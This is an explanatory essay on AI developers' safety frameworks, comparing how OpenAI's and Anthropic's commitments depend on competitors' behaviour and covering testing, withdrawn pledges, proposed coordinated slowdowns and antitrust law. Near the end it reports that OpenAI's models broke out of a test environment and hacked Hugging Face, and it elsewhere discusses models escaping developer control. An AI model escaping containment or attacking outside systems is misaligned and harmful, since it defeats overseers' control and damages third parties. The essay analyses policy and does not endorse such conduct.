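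OpenAI allows for the possibility that a competitor will release a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

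Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. One worry is that each company will point to another's lapse until they have all lowered their standards. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid this race to the bottom. But a company can satisfy it by being only slightly more careful than a very careless rival, so avoiding the race depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

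Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly. If the existing risk is high, the group could judge weaker safeguards sufficient before anyone invokes the clause about competitors.

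In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that August.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once it has good evidence about its competitors, whereas OpenAI's safeguards are required until it has confirmed a competitor's lapse. The difference matters because companies know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

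Suppose A has four competitors. Each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, and A has a 50% chance of being able to find out whether it does, with all of these chances independent. All four have strong safeguards 41% of the time, but A can confirm this only 2.6% of the time. So if A has promised to match them once it can confirm that all four have strong safeguards, it will almost never have to. If A has instead promised to keep its own safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor lacks them, it stays bound 66% of the time.

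The default also affects how hard a company investigates its competitors. Under the first promise, A has a commercial reason not to investigate, since finding that they follow the norm would cost it money. Under the second, it has a reason to investigate and to suspect that they don't follow it. The second bias seems less harmful, because A would at least have to produce its evidence.

Even one careless competitor can matter under either approach. Suppose B, C and D have strong safeguards for their highly capable models and E does not. If A had Anthropic's policy, it would have no commitment to delay, even though four of the five would be complying if A did. A would still have to try to match a safeguard of B's that was clearly better and cost no more.

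If A had OpenAI's policy, it could lower its safeguards after E's release, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether it would depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who can already use E's model gains little from A's. But a model that escapes A's control is dangerous whatever E has released, so A would usually have to keep its safeguards against escape. OpenAI's condition therefore separates dangers that A can reduce alone from those that need everybody's cooperation, whereas Anthropic's second scenario treats them alike.

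The defaults matter even more if every developer adopts the same policy. If all five made Anthropic's second commitment and none was in the lead, they could all go without strong safeguards and still keep their word, like A and B with their conditional promises. Under OpenAI's clause, none of the five could lower its safeguards if all had started with adequate ones, because the least protective developer could not point to a rival with weaker safeguards. A developer that didn't follow the clause could still start a decline, though the others would have to remain more protective than that developer.

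| | Anthropic's first two commitments | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| If evidence about competitors is unclear | No commitment to delay | The required safeguards stay in place |
| What changes this | Evidence of a clear lead, or of strong safeguards at all leading competitors | Confirmation of one competitor's lapse |
| If one leading competitor out of four is careless | No commitment to delay | OpenAI may lower safeguards, on conditions |
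| If every developer has the same policy | All can lack strong safeguards without breaking it | Nobody can be the first to lower them |

This doesn't make OpenAI's policy stricter overall. Anthropic's first two commitments cover only its most advanced models, and it has separate plans for less capable ones. OpenAI's leadership can also reject its safety group's recommendations, and either company can rewrite its policy.

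### Whether the conditions cover testing

Competitors' behavior can change what the two companies do about the dangers they find, but neither company makes testing depend on it. OpenAI requires automated tests before release for every model its framework covers, and a competitor's lapse affects only the safeguards. Anthropic has to include test results in its risk reports whether or not any of its three scenarios applies.

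So neither D nor E could use these policies to justify skipping their tests. Dividing commitments this way makes sense because tests take far less time than an open-ended pause, and a company that doesn't test can't know whether a pause is needed.

But testing protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Suppose A tests its heater, finds that it can catch fire, and sells it anyway because D's heater has the same fault. A's customers are no safer than if A had never tested it, and they have a stronger complaint, because A knew about the danger. A should at least tell them. Publishing the results also helps other people protect themselves, as when hospitals prepare for a kind of attack that a new AI model makes easier. So an unconditional commitment to test is worth much more if it comes with an unconditional commitment to publish.

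### Withdrawing a pledge

Anthropic's change in February raises the question of whether its earlier pledge still binds it. If the pledge was a promise, Anthropic could not release itself from it. But the 2025 version of the policy already explained how Anthropic could amend it, with the approval of its board and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The pledge was therefore at most a promise that readers knew Anthropic could change.

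An amendment clause doesn't permit every amendment. An employer that reserves the right to change its pension scheme can't fairly abolish it a week before a long-serving employee retires. The employee has relied on the scheme, and reliance can create a duty even without a promise. T.M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people who have led others to expect something of them must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss the others would suffer by relying on it. An early warning is sometimes enough, but in other cases they may have to pay compensation or do what they said they would do.

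Suppose A pledges to test for ten years, and B relies on the pledge and spends $2 million on extra space at the shared laboratory. If A withdraws with a year's notice and B can rent out the space, A may owe nothing more. If A leaves the next day, it probably owes B part of the $2 million. B's reliance alone doesn't oblige A to test for the full ten years in either case.

Several groups may have relied on Anthropic's pledge in a similar way. Some employees may have joined because of it. Competitors borrowed from the policy. OpenAI notes that two of the reports it prepares under its own framework parallel Anthropic's. GovAI points out that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator who thought a leading company had already bound itself to pause might have seen less need to require a pause by law.

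Anthropic published the new version on the day it took effect, so none of these groups had time to adjust. Employees can still leave, and legislators can still amend their laws. But warning the public does little good, because people can't escape a pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls. Their claim against Anthropic rests on the danger itself, so they would have it even if the company had never made a pledge.

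One defence of the change is that withdrawing a pledge openly is better than breaking it under pressure, and a company that has come to think a pledge unwise should say so. Anthropic (2026) explained at the time that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Anthropic had also never fully ruled out taking competitors' behaviour into account, so anyone who had read the footnote had less reason to count on a pause in every circumstance.

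Still, an unconditional pledge to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is hard. While a company can easily supply the safeguards it needs, it gives up nothing by making the pledge and gains trust. An insurer that cancels its flood policies as the river rises can't defend itself by saying that no house has flooded yet. If Anthropic benefited from the pledge for two years, it owes the people who trusted it more than an explanation. It could, for example, name the circumstances in which it would still pause alone, or let an outside body decide whether its competitors' behaviour justifies going ahead.

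### Offers to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole AI industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, with governments involved where necessary. The last and hardest step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

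It makes sense to start with outside evaluators, because a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else, and they can supply the evidence needed to apply conditional commitments. If every leading developer admitted them, Anthropic could find out whether its competitors had strong safeguards instead of guessing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply endorses the full plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public release. Delaying releases is a different kind of restraint from slowing research, because a model can endanger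 people before its developer releases it. If one company takes pacing to mean slower research and another takes it to mean later releases, each can think that it is keeping its commitment and the other is not.

OpenAI had already shown in August that a company can stop some work without waiting for other companies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also said an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which its framework requires a halt until adequate safeguards exist. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold. It said new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average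 of 20%.

This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. It is weaker evidence about long pauses, because the main pause lasted two weeks and OpenAI kept working on its products and other research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the time that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pauses between companies and countries.

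When companies are hurrying because their competitors are, it makes sense for each to offer to slow down if the others do. Such an offer is much less suited to a danger in one company's own laboratory. For example, after its models attacked outside companies, OpenAI had reason to stop and repair its defences whatever Anthropic or Google was doing.

### Competition law

Rivals that agree to hold back may also break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it generally lets a company decide on its own to produce less or release a product later. A company can therefore usually pause on its own, even because it expects its rivals to pause, as long as they have not agreed to do so.

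On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

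The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to a private agreement between the companies. Public statements of support are rather weak evidence of such an agreement, especially when Musk and Amodei may have had different kinds of restraint in mind. But an offer like "we will slow down if you do" invites acceptance, and a court could treat a clear enough reply as an agreement.

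Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court replied that an industry that thinks competition is harmful must take its case to Congress. American courts have usually been more tolerant of shared technical standards. The five developers would probably be safer legally if they agreed on how to test for fire risks than if they agreed not to release a product before June.

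The companies disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers or at least enabled them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks, apparently without planning a general slowdown. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about certain threats, including loss of control and biological attacks. The exemption would help companies learn what their competitors know but would not authorise them to pause together.

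The law therefore makes it risky for everybody to sign the same pledge, which is the best remedy for the gap in conditional promises. Separate policies that depend on competitors' behaviour are legally safer, but companies can all follow theirs without any of them holding back. Legislation could solve both problems by requiring the restraint or by permitting a supervised agreement. A developer that says it would pause if its rivals did has a particular reason to support such a law, because the law would meet its condition. If it opposes every version of the law, its rivals can reasonably doubt that it meant the offer.
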